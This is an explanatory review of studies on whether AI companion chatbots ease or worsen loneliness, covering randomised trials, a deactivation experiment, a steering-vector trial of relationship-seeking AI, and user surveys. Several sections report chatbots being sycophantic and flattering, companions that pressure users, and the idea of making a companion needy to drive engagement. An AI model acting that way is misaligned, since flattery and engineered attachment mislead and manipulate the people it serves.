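Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily relief leads to more lasting relief. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, another texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence a day about how things were going.

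The researchers had tried hard to make Sam good company. In Hepburn's interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li says they drew on decades of research into what makes a supportive friend. Sam was quite similar to Ruth's app. It listened, validated feelings, celebrated good news, used emojis, and could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days earlier.

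Only the students who texted another student ended up significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%, compared with around 2% for both Sam and the diary. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so we can't convert them into standard deviations without more information. But students felt less bad after texting Sam than after writing in the diary, and Li compares the chatbot to a "digital painkiller", which removes the symptom for a while.

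A chatbot can therefore lift someone's mood every day for two weeks and still leave her about as lonely as if she had kept a one-sentence diary instead. This fits the week-long experiment well. So a company that asked users how they felt right after a chat would have collected good ratings for Sam.

A stranger did better even though Sam scored well above the human partners for empathy when the researchers had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. But the students were less empathetic towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone else. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. If it is right, an awkward implication is that a company could give users something to look after by making the companion needy. Some users already describe companions that pressure them in this way.

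A more mundane explanation is that a fellow student is useful, because she can say which lecturer to avoid and invite you to things. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of those with the diary.

De Freitas doubts that the comparison was fair, because the human pairs met briefly in person beforehand and it was unclear to him whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li's interview confirms that Sam did remember them, but the in-person meeting is a weakness. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, also mentions the meeting, and adds that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so their loneliness couldn't fall much. Dunn herself says that companions might be valuable to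 more isolated people, such as the elderly, who don't have a campus full of people to meet.

The trial was also too small to show that Sam did nothing. With about 100 people in each group, it would probably have missed an advantage of 0.1 SD over the diary. It is safer to conclude that Sam helped less than a person did, as Li (2025) does in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a thesis based on the same trial.

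### Three weeks

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a commercial chatbot, or playing word games. At four points they measured loneliness with the 20-item UCLA scale and *social health* with a questionnaire about things like belonging in one's community and enjoying activities with other people. Overall, they found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, social health, or people's relationships.

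This result is mildly reassuring about using Replika for ten minutes a day. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD in either direction. It was also poorly suited to detecting displacement, because the word games took as much time as Replika did. If ten minutes on a phone kept people from calling their friends, it did so in both groups, and the comparison would show no difference.

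Guingrich and Graziano think the average obscures differences between participants. Those who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. The researchers call this second link a possible cause for concern. However, participants rated the effect from harmful to helpful, and the main impact score counts only how far each answer was from neutral. A woman who thought Replika had rescued her marriage would get the same score as one who thought it had wrecked hers. The researchers also didn't randomise how humanlike people found the chatbot, so the link might arise because people who are quick to see meaning in things both see a mind in Replika and report that it changed their lives.

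A much larger three-week trial found a small effect that depends on how the chatbot talks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters with an AI every other day, except for a control group that used no AI for this. They randomised the AI's style. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user.

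People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They still preferred advice from friends and family to the AI's, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did (0.19 SD).

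One explanation is that an effortlessly understanding listener makes other listeners seem worse. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic AI, this gap was only 0.13 points, and its narrowing statistically accounts for about 41% of the loss in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect to need more effort to get a friend or relative to understand them (0.18 SD), and made them more inclined to think they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 SD). After spending half an hour telling the app about her bad meeting, Ruth may no longer feel like telling her sister.

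The researchers tested whether sycophantic AI simply turns people against whoever they are complaining about in a further experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with it didn't make them blame the other person more.

The finding about satisfaction with social interactions needs repeating because the measure was exploratory, though the researchers had registered it in advance. It is good evidence that developers can make a chatbot worse for people's social lives by making it more agreeable. But because the study compared one chatbot with another, it doesn't show whether either group was better or worse off than it would have been without AI. The finding about time has the same limit. Both groups talked to an AI for roughly as long, so any time this took from friends would have been about the same in each.

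### Four weeks, and a paper that changed

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the most widely quoted trial. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal, or anything they liked), making nine conditions. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use, meaning compulsive, harmful use.

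The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people using voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, and that these advantages faded with heavy use. The abstract of the October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of any condition, only an association in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. 404 Media still repeated the March findings in its 2026 article about Li's trial.

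Even in March the benefit of voice for loneliness was tiny, at about a twentieth of a standard deviation. It also came from an analysis that compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which can undo the randomisation. People used the voice versions for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. A six-minute user was therefore typical in the engaging voice group but unusually keen in the text group. If people use the chatbot for longer when they are having a lonely month, the six-minute text users will be lonelier than the six-minute voice users, and voice will seem to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect. This may partly explain why the benefit didn't survive.

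People chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28, so the association with heavy use isn't a randomised result either.

The pattern could arise even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 participants have a bad month, perhaps because of a breakup or a parent's death. They talk to the chatbot for 12 minutes a day and end up with a loneliness score of 2.8 on the scale from 1 to 4. The other 80 talk for four minutes a day and end up at 2.1. Average use is then 5.6 minutes, close to the real figure of 5.3, and heavy users are lonelier by 0.7 points. Bad months would be about equally common in all nine conditions, whether people typed or talked, so comparing the conditions would show no difference. The revised abstract reports this combination of results. We might also see it if heavy use did make people lonelier, provided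 that the amount of use didn't differ much between the nine conditions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by asking some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for 45.

The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it, because everyone used it. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the same trial, the researchers list the lack of a group without AI among the flaws they would fix next time. They also note that participants had to discuss topics that may have bored them, and that 28 days may have been too short for anything to change.

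De Freitas's review mentions one longer trial that did include a group without an app. Over six weeks, college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than that group and felt more connected to their university. This is the most encouraging result from a trial lasting weeks. But the product was designed to improve wellbeing, so the result may be weak evidence about products people use for romance or late-night company.

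### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly study how new users react. Someone who has used one for two years may have arranged her life around it, and her friends may have got used to hearing from her less. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore studied 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT any messages from other devices.

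The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the others. They saw people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt they had more social support (0.10 SD). In daily surveys they reported contact with more people, and the difference grew over the two weeks. Their working hours, emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change detectably.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, when people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This isn't good evidence that the effect had grown, because only 442 people answered the follow-up survey and the margins of error on the two figures overlap a good deal. It is a little surprising that the effect lasted, but perhaps people kept up the habit of asking each other things. They also said they were using AI less than the comparison group, although the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed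 no clear difference.

Few of the conversations that AI had been displacing were intimate. For 84% of the participants, productivity was the most frequent use, and only about 3% of the conversation topics in their histories concerned relationships or personal reflection. After the experiment, some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Even practical questions like these can lead to social contact. If Ruth asks a colleague about a payroll rule, he may answer wrongly, but he may also mention that everyone is going out on Thursday. If she gets her answer from an AI assistant instead, she doesn't hear about the outing, whether or not the assistant seems caring.

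The trial therefore suggests that AI can displace contact with people even for someone who has never confided in it, but it has little to do with apparent care. We can't infer from it what would happen if Ruth gave up a companion she talks to every night. She might ring her sister, but she might also lie awake feeling wretched. Two weeks without AI left the participants' emotional state unchanged, but few of them had been relying on it for comfort, so that finding is little reassurance about Ruth.

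Only a minority of participants described directly replacing AI use with contact with people. When Zhao and colleagues sorted what participants wrote about their social lives, 42% of the answers reported improvement and 42% reported little or no change. About 19% mentioned seeking out more interaction, 9% having more free time or fewer distractions, and 8% turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A small average effect could easily reflect a noticeable change for some people and none for the rest.

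The result has weak points. Participants knew what they were giving up, and many people believe that time away from screens is good for them, so some may have reported what they expected to feel. The comparison group lost more people before the final survey (26% against 14%), perhaps because its members could earn a bonus of under $6 for complying, while the others could earn $80. If those who left were busy people with plenty of friends, the comparison group would look lonelier than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates. Among people who were meant to abstain for two weeks and finished the survey, about a fifth didn't fully abstain, which would tend to make the effect look smaller. The main loneliness result, with a p-value of 0.028, isn't far from what chance alone might produce.

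In Zhao and colleagues' data, how long people had used AI each day made practically no difference to how much less lonely they became after stopping. If more time with a chatbot makes people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained the most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, which could mean that displacement builds up slowly, though early adopters differ from later ones in many other ways. People spent most of their AI time on practical tasks, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that heavy use caused the loneliness associated with it in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial.

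### How the comparison group changes the result

The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment shows this best because it had several comparison groups. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to the chatbot. The table compares this drop with the change in each of the other groups. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

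| What the other group did for 15 minutes | Extra fall in loneliness with the chatbot | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Sat alone with no device | 11.7 points | 7 to 17 |
| Watched YouTube | 3.7 points | −1 to 8 |
| Talked to another person | −0.4 points | −7 to 6 |

The chatbot looks very good compared with sitting alone, though over 40% of its advantage comes from the group that sat alone getting worse. It may have no advantage over YouTube. A company could run the experiment with only the first comparison and truthfully advertise a result that makes its product seem much better than it is, since few people spend their evenings sitting in silence with their phones off.

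The longer trials follow a similar pattern. The clearest benefits come from the two that compared a chatbot with nothing, the week of daily chats and the six weeks with a wellness app. When the comparison was a diary or word games, the benefit for loneliness was too small to detect, and when it was a fellow student, the chatbot did worse. The trials also differ in length, products and participants, so we can't attribute all of this to the comparison group. But the pattern suggests that some of the apparent benefit of a chatbot comes from having something to do every day or from the attention of researchers, which people assigned to keep a diary can get too.

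No single comparison group is right for everybody. The housebound man who has outlived his relatives might otherwise be sitting alone, so the first row of the table may describe him well. On an evening when Ruth would otherwise watch television, YouTube is a fair stand-in. On an evening when she would have rung her sister, the nearest comparison is the student who texted another student. Even that probably makes the app look too good, because a sister of 40 years is likely to be worth more than a stranger.

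To work out the effect on a whole population of users, we also need to know what they would have done without the chatbot. Suppose a quarter of the people who text a chatbot like Sam would otherwise have texted a person, and the rest would have done something about as useful as the diary. On the figures from Li's trial, people in the first group each miss out on a drop in loneliness of about seven percentage points, and the others lose nothing. The average loss is a little under two points, which would probably be too small to detect in a trial of 300 people. We can't learn whether the true share is a quarter or a twentieth from a trial that assigns people to a diary or word games, because the researchers choose what those people do instead of texting the chatbot.

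The great advantage of taking the chatbot away, as Zhao and colleagues did, is that participants do whatever people like them do without AI, rather than an assigned activity such as ringing a friend or watching television. For some participants, that involved other people. The same design would suit nightly users of companion apps, ideally for several months, but recruiting them would be hard. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and the users most attached to a companion are the most likely to refuse that offer. The payment people will accept to go without a product is also one way to measure how much they value it.

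## An experiment that varied how strongly the system sought a relationship

To find out how apparent care affects people, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the product the same. The largest attempt so far is the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. All participants talked to the same underlying model, but some got a version designed to try hard to befriend them and others got one designed to stay distant.

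### Turning apparent care up and down

The obvious way to make a chatbot friendlier is to instruct it to be friendly, but users can give it instructions too. If someone in the cold group types "talk to me like we're close friends", the chatbot may well comply, which in effect moves her into the warm group.

The researchers used a *steering vector* instead. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and reworks those lists in one layer after another before it produces the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer. With *h* for the model's numbers and *v* for the vector, the layer passes on

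*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the strength. If λ is positive the replies shift one way, if it is negative they shift the other way, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

To find a suitable *v*, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoidant ones more likely. Relationship-seeking here covers humour, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience, confiding in the user, and showing a personal interest in her.

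They then made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. The vector was also hard to talk out of its effect. When simulated users asked steered models to change their manner, the models' scores for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that had only received instructions to be friendly dropped by about 4 points when a user asked for less. (The steered models in this test had λ at ±1.5, which is stronger than anything participants got.)

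The vector changes sycophancy as well as warmth. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Retraining a chatbot to sound warmer has a similar side effect, but chatbots retrained to sound colder stayed as accurate as the originals, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The trial therefore compares a warm and rather flattering chatbot with a cool and less flattering one, and we can't say how much of any effect comes from the warmth. Ruth's app seems to be both very warm and very flattering.

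### Who talked to what

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy debates, with half in each group, and whether the system could draw on the person's earlier chats. About 89% of participants finished.

The separate, non-randomised group who talked to the AI only once had 1,506 people, who answered the final questions a month later.

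Even the full month involved little chatbot use compared with Ruth's. Twenty-one ten-minute sessions total three and a half hours, and she passes that on her fifth night.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers have good reasons to distinguish wanting something from enjoying it, even though people usually want what they like. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the best-known account, a 1993 theory that the brain's dopamine systems produce the pull towards a drug but not the pleasure of taking it. In some people, repeated use makes these systems more sensitive for a long time. The pull then gets stronger but the pleasure doesn't, so someone can crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

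Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether something milder happens with chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each chat to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad people felt when the conversations ended, which they call separation distress.

The second measure, a questionnaire about sadness, can't capture "wanting" as the theory defines it, which is a pull that a person may not be conscious of. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that the theory's originators put the word in quotation marks to distinguish it from the everyday sense. Sadness isn't quite the everyday sense either, since people are often sad on the last day of a holiday without wanting to stay for good. The trial's question about whether people intended to seek AI companionship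 in future comes closer to ordinary wanting, but the researchers asked it only at the start and the end.

### What happened over the month

The table gives the average gap between the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) and the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero), in points out of 100.

| What people rated | Gap | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
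| How likeable it was | +5.4 | The gap shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, which could be chance | No clear change |
| Sadness when chats ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Relying on it between chats | +2.7 | No clear difference in trend |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

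Engagement ratings for the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings for the distant ones rose by about as much. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, but people still found the friendly versions more engaging.

Sadness, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and it rose faster with relationship-seeking AI. That difference was small, at 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. Growing attachment would produce this pattern, but so would people taking a question about endings more seriously once an ending was near.

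Since people may answer such questions out of politeness, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioral test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI first. The pay was fixed, so anyone who accepted used their own unpaid time. Among people who had chatted with the AI for a month, 44% accepted, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it only once. Those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness, averaging 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left without saying goodbye.

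But people said goodbye to the friendly and distant versions about equally often, partly because more people than expected said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond. About 16% of those people felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at +0.5, and the version at +1, which seemed more caring, put some people off. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Perhaps the 2024 model was also clumsy at intimacy, and a better one could go further before people recoiled. Because the experiment tested only five strengths, the true peak could be anywhere around +0.5.

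Memory made no difference on most measures, even though most people whose version had it noticed that it stored details about them. People also judged the friendly versions to be more personalised when those versions had no memory. Ruth may think she likes her app because it asks about Tuesday's meeting, but much of the appeal could come from the tone of the question.

People's beliefs about AI also changed over the month. Those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though on average people still saw it as a tool. They thought AI seemed more conscious (11 points) and were somewhat readier to believe that it really is (5 points). A single conversation had no such effect. The Elon University survey found only a correlation between heavy use and the belief that AI cares. In this experiment, the researchers assigned friendliness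 at random, so they could show that it changed people's beliefs. All five versions were the same model with one list of numbers added or subtracted, so how conscious each one seemed is probably not good evidence about whether AI in general is conscious.

### Mood and emotional health

People felt about 3 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. This benefit shrank over the month.

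How strongly the system sought a relationship had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health over the month. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health. In the February revision, emotional health in the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Another version of the paper reports a difference of −0.02 SD (−0.10 to 0.06) and finds no detectable difference in social health.

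This null result is informative, whereas many in this field come from trials too small to detect an effect. If the narrower interval is right, the chatbot's friendliness probably changed average emotional health by at most a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. That is evidence against the expectation that a month of apparent care would do visible damage, and equally against the claim that it works as a treatment. The result doesn't show how a month with either version compares with using no chatbot.

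The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those assigned to politics (0.09 SD lower in the other version of the paper). On a bell curve, a drop of 0.06 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The effect is tiny, but it is slight evidence against the idea that talking about their feelings with an AI every day does people good.

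This difference could have arisen because emotional chats made people worse off or because political chats made them better off. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI once. The political group was doing better than those people, and the emotional group about the same. They therefore interpreted the result as an opportunity cost, meaning that people who talked about their feelings missed the benefit of talking about politics.

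The estimate behind this reading doesn't match its reported interval. In the February revision, the political group's gain is 0.09 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be roughly in the middle of the interval, but it is close to the bottom. The other version of the paper has the same interval with a gain of 0.16 SD, which is near the middle. Somebody probably updated the estimate but not the interval. If so, the gain is 0.09 SD and its margin of error is unknown.

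This interpretation would be uncertain even with a correct interval, because participants weren't randomised between the single-chat group and the others. The trial can't rule out that a month of daily paid tasks gives people a bit of structure and raises everyone's emotional health by 0.09 SD, whatever the tasks are. In that case, the political conversations would have had no effect, and the emotional ones would have done a little direct harm.

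The comparison also doesn't match the choice most users face. Ruth, for example, isn't choosing between telling her app about her divorce and debating housing policy with it. But the finding does suggest that going over one's troubles every night isn't automatically better than thinking about something else.

### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They fitted a trend line to each person's ratings of how much she liked the AI, and another to her sadness when chats ended. That sorts people into four groups, and one version of the paper gives the shares:

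- 45% liked the AI more over time and got sadder when chats ended.
- 19% went down on both.
- 13% liked it more and got less sad.
- 23% liked it less but got sadder.

The researchers treat the last pattern as a sign of dependency forming. They measured how much relationship-seeking AI raised its frequency using the *number needed to harm*, a figure from epidemiology. This is the number of people who must be exposed for one more to show the bad outcome, or 1 divided by the difference in risk. In the February revision, it is 23 for relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI, so the risk was about 4.3 percentage points higher (1/23). It is also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking AI and emotional topics compared with people who had neither.

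That last comparison has an odds ratio of 1.70. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and people often misread an odds ratio of 1.70 as a 70% higher risk. With a baseline risk of about 19%, the number needed to harm follows in four steps:

1. The baseline odds are 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.235.
2. Multiplying by 1.70 gives odds of 0.399.
3. Turning these back into a risk gives 0.399 / 1.399 = 28.5%.
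4. The difference is 9.5 percentage points, and 1 / 0.095 is 10.5, or about 11 people.

Out of every 100 people who discussed emotional topics with the friendly AI, about 28 showed the pattern, and about 19 of them would have shown it anyway.

The estimated number needed to harm, 11, is imprecise. If the researchers split people evenly between the conditions, each side of the comparison had about 400 people, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.6 to 15.4 percentage points. That corresponds to a number needed to harm between about 7 and 28.

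The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an increase in the pattern. This is acceptable when researchers have predicted the direction, but it halves the p-value. The other version of the paper has 20, 28 and 12 in place of 23, 23 and 11, and reports p = 0.037 for emotional topics alone. A two-sided test would make that about 0.07, which most journals would call non-significant. The other two results would still be significant.

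### Is it dependency?

A bigger worry is that the pattern depends only on the direction of two trend lines. A participant whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while her sadness rose from 10 to 12 would fall into the same group as one who had come to resent the AI and cried whenever they parted. The sadness trend is also based on only four weekly readings.

The friendly versions could even produce more cases without making anyone sadder. Suppose sadness rises for 68% of people, the overall share in the list above, whichever version they get. Suppose also that liking falls for 28% of people who discuss politics with the distant AI and for 42% of those who discuss emotional topics with the friendly one, because more of the second group get bored. If the two trends are unrelated, the pattern will appear in 19% of the first group (0.68 × 0.28) and 29% of the second. The number needed to harm would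 then be about 11, and all the extra cases would come from boredom.

This can't be the full explanation, because participants' liking and wanting mostly moved together and the friendly versions had a small effect on sadness. But it may account for a good part of the result. The distant versions became more likeable over time and the friendly ones less so, and these shifts were clearer than the difference in how fast sadness grew. If liking and wanting had been independent, 29% of all participants would have shown the dependency pattern, but 23% did.

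Clinicians would want much more evidence before using the word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues found that the research falls short of showing either true attachment to AI or a distinct behavioural addiction. They define use as a problem when someone loses control over it, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite real harm. These signs could not easily appear in a trial that fixed how long people talked and paid them to turn up. The reviewers criticise how the whole field uses these labels, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of this particular trial.

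The paper is more cautious than some accounts of it about whether attachment and distress reinforce each other. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the AI Security Institute said that relationships with AI lead to "self reinforcement loops" of attachment and distress. In the trial, a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But the evidence for a loop is a correlation between feeling sadder at partings and wanting more companionship later. Something else, such as being keen on AI from the start, could explain both.

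It is hard to say whether this applies to Ruth. She chose her app, uses it for far longer than the participants used the AI, and has no end date. The participants were a cross-section of people willing to do paid studies online, and most had not sought companionship from AI. People who have sought it may be more susceptible, or may get more out of it. Lonelier participants found the AI slightly less engaging than others did but wanted more AI companionship in future, which is a little worrying. However, Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether combining a friendly AI with emotional topics affected some kinds of people more than others, and no difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

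### Models are getting friendlier

To place ordinary chatbots on their scale, the researchers also gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 came out at a λ of about 0.28, a little over halfway from unsteered Llama to the strength that people in the trial found most appealing.

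One model did all the scoring, and the series stops in 2025, so it doesn't measure how friendly current models are or show why scores rose. Training on approval is an obvious possible cause, and the trial shows how it could mislead a developer. A company that compared the friendly and distant versions after one conversation would see an 11-point advantage in engagement, nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month.

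A longer test would reduce the error but might not change the decision. After twenty sessions the friendly versions were still 4 points ahead, so a company that chose by engagement would ship one of them. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the distant versions would have caught up about eleven sessions later, in the seventh week, though trends like these tend to flatten out. Users might also have left the distant versions by then, since nobody would have been paying them to come back.

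## Studies that follow users over months

Ruth has talked to her app every night for a year, without being paid to. We can't learn much about someone like her from trials that lasted a few weeks and mostly recruited people who weren't looking for a companion. Surveys of existing users cover longer periods and much heavier use. But these users chose whether to start, how much to talk and when to stop, so the heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

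### What one survey can show

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters such as friends, lovers and mentors. Of these adults, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

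When the researchers asked people their main reason for using the app, only 11.8% picked companionship. But 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots, and 93% of those who donated chats had had at least one conversation that looked like companionship. Emotional support came up in 80% of the donated sessions and romantic role-play in 68%. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but a company that counts only users who say they came for companionship will probably miss most of the users who find companionship in the app.

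People who picked companionship scored 0.48 standard deviations lower on wellbeing than people who picked something else (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or were more willing to confide in it. Among users in general, though, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, so heavy use did not by itself indicate low wellbeing.

Like the Elon University survey, these figures can't show whether relying on a chatbot for company makes people unhappy, because unhappy people also have more reason to look for company and more to confide once they find it.

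People with few friends also had lower wellbeing, but this is partly because of how the questionnaire measures it. Three of its six wellbeing questions are about loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging, so someone without friends will tend to score low even if she is otherwise content.

Some public accounts of the study treat it as evidence of cause and effect. Stanford (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab did the research, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but a single survey can't show it. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is about vulnerable users in particular. People with small social networks were slightly more likely to pick companionship (about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation). But Zhang and colleagues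 found no evidence that using the app for companionship was more strongly linked to low wellbeing in these people than in those with larger networks.

### Which came first

If researchers survey the same people more than once, they can check whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. A common method is the *cross-lagged panel*. Suppose they ask people about both in January and again in May. They then estimate two equations:

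Loneliness in May = *a* × loneliness in January + *b* × use in January

Use in May = *c* × use in January + *d* × loneliness in January

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how much people stay the same. To estimate *b*, the researchers compare people who were equally lonely in January and check whether those who used the chatbot more were lonelier by May. To estimate *d*, they compare people who used it equally in January and check whether the lonelier ones used it more by May. If *b* is positive and *d* is zero, use seems to lead to loneliness rather than the reverse.

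This is better evidence than a single survey, but *b* can be positive even if the chatbot does nothing. One reason is that loneliness scores are imprecise. Suppose frequent users typically score 60 and non-users 50, and everyone's score moves up or down by about 5 from month to month. Take a frequent user and a non-user who both scored 55 in January. The frequent user was probably having a good month and the non-user a bad one. By May they will probably be back at about 60 and 50, and it will look as if the chatbot made the frequent user lonelier. With three or more surveys, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with her own usual level.

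Knowing which came first doesn't help when something else in a person's life is changing. If Ruth installed the app while her marriage was failing and became lonely after she moved away, the app came before the loneliness, but the failing marriage caused both. A slowly developing depression could also cause both. The gap between surveys matters too. If the app makes Ruth lonelier for a week at a time, researchers who survey her every four months may miss the effect or attribute it to the wrong cause.

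Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for links in both directions. Both had worked on the UBC trial in which students texted a stranger or a chatbot. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 people completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were probably much lighter users than Ruth.

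People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

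In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a person's general sense of connection is stable, so a subtle effect is more likely to show up in how isolated they feel. That makes sense, but a bad week can also more easily affect the answer to a single question, and using two measures makes a chance result more likely. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

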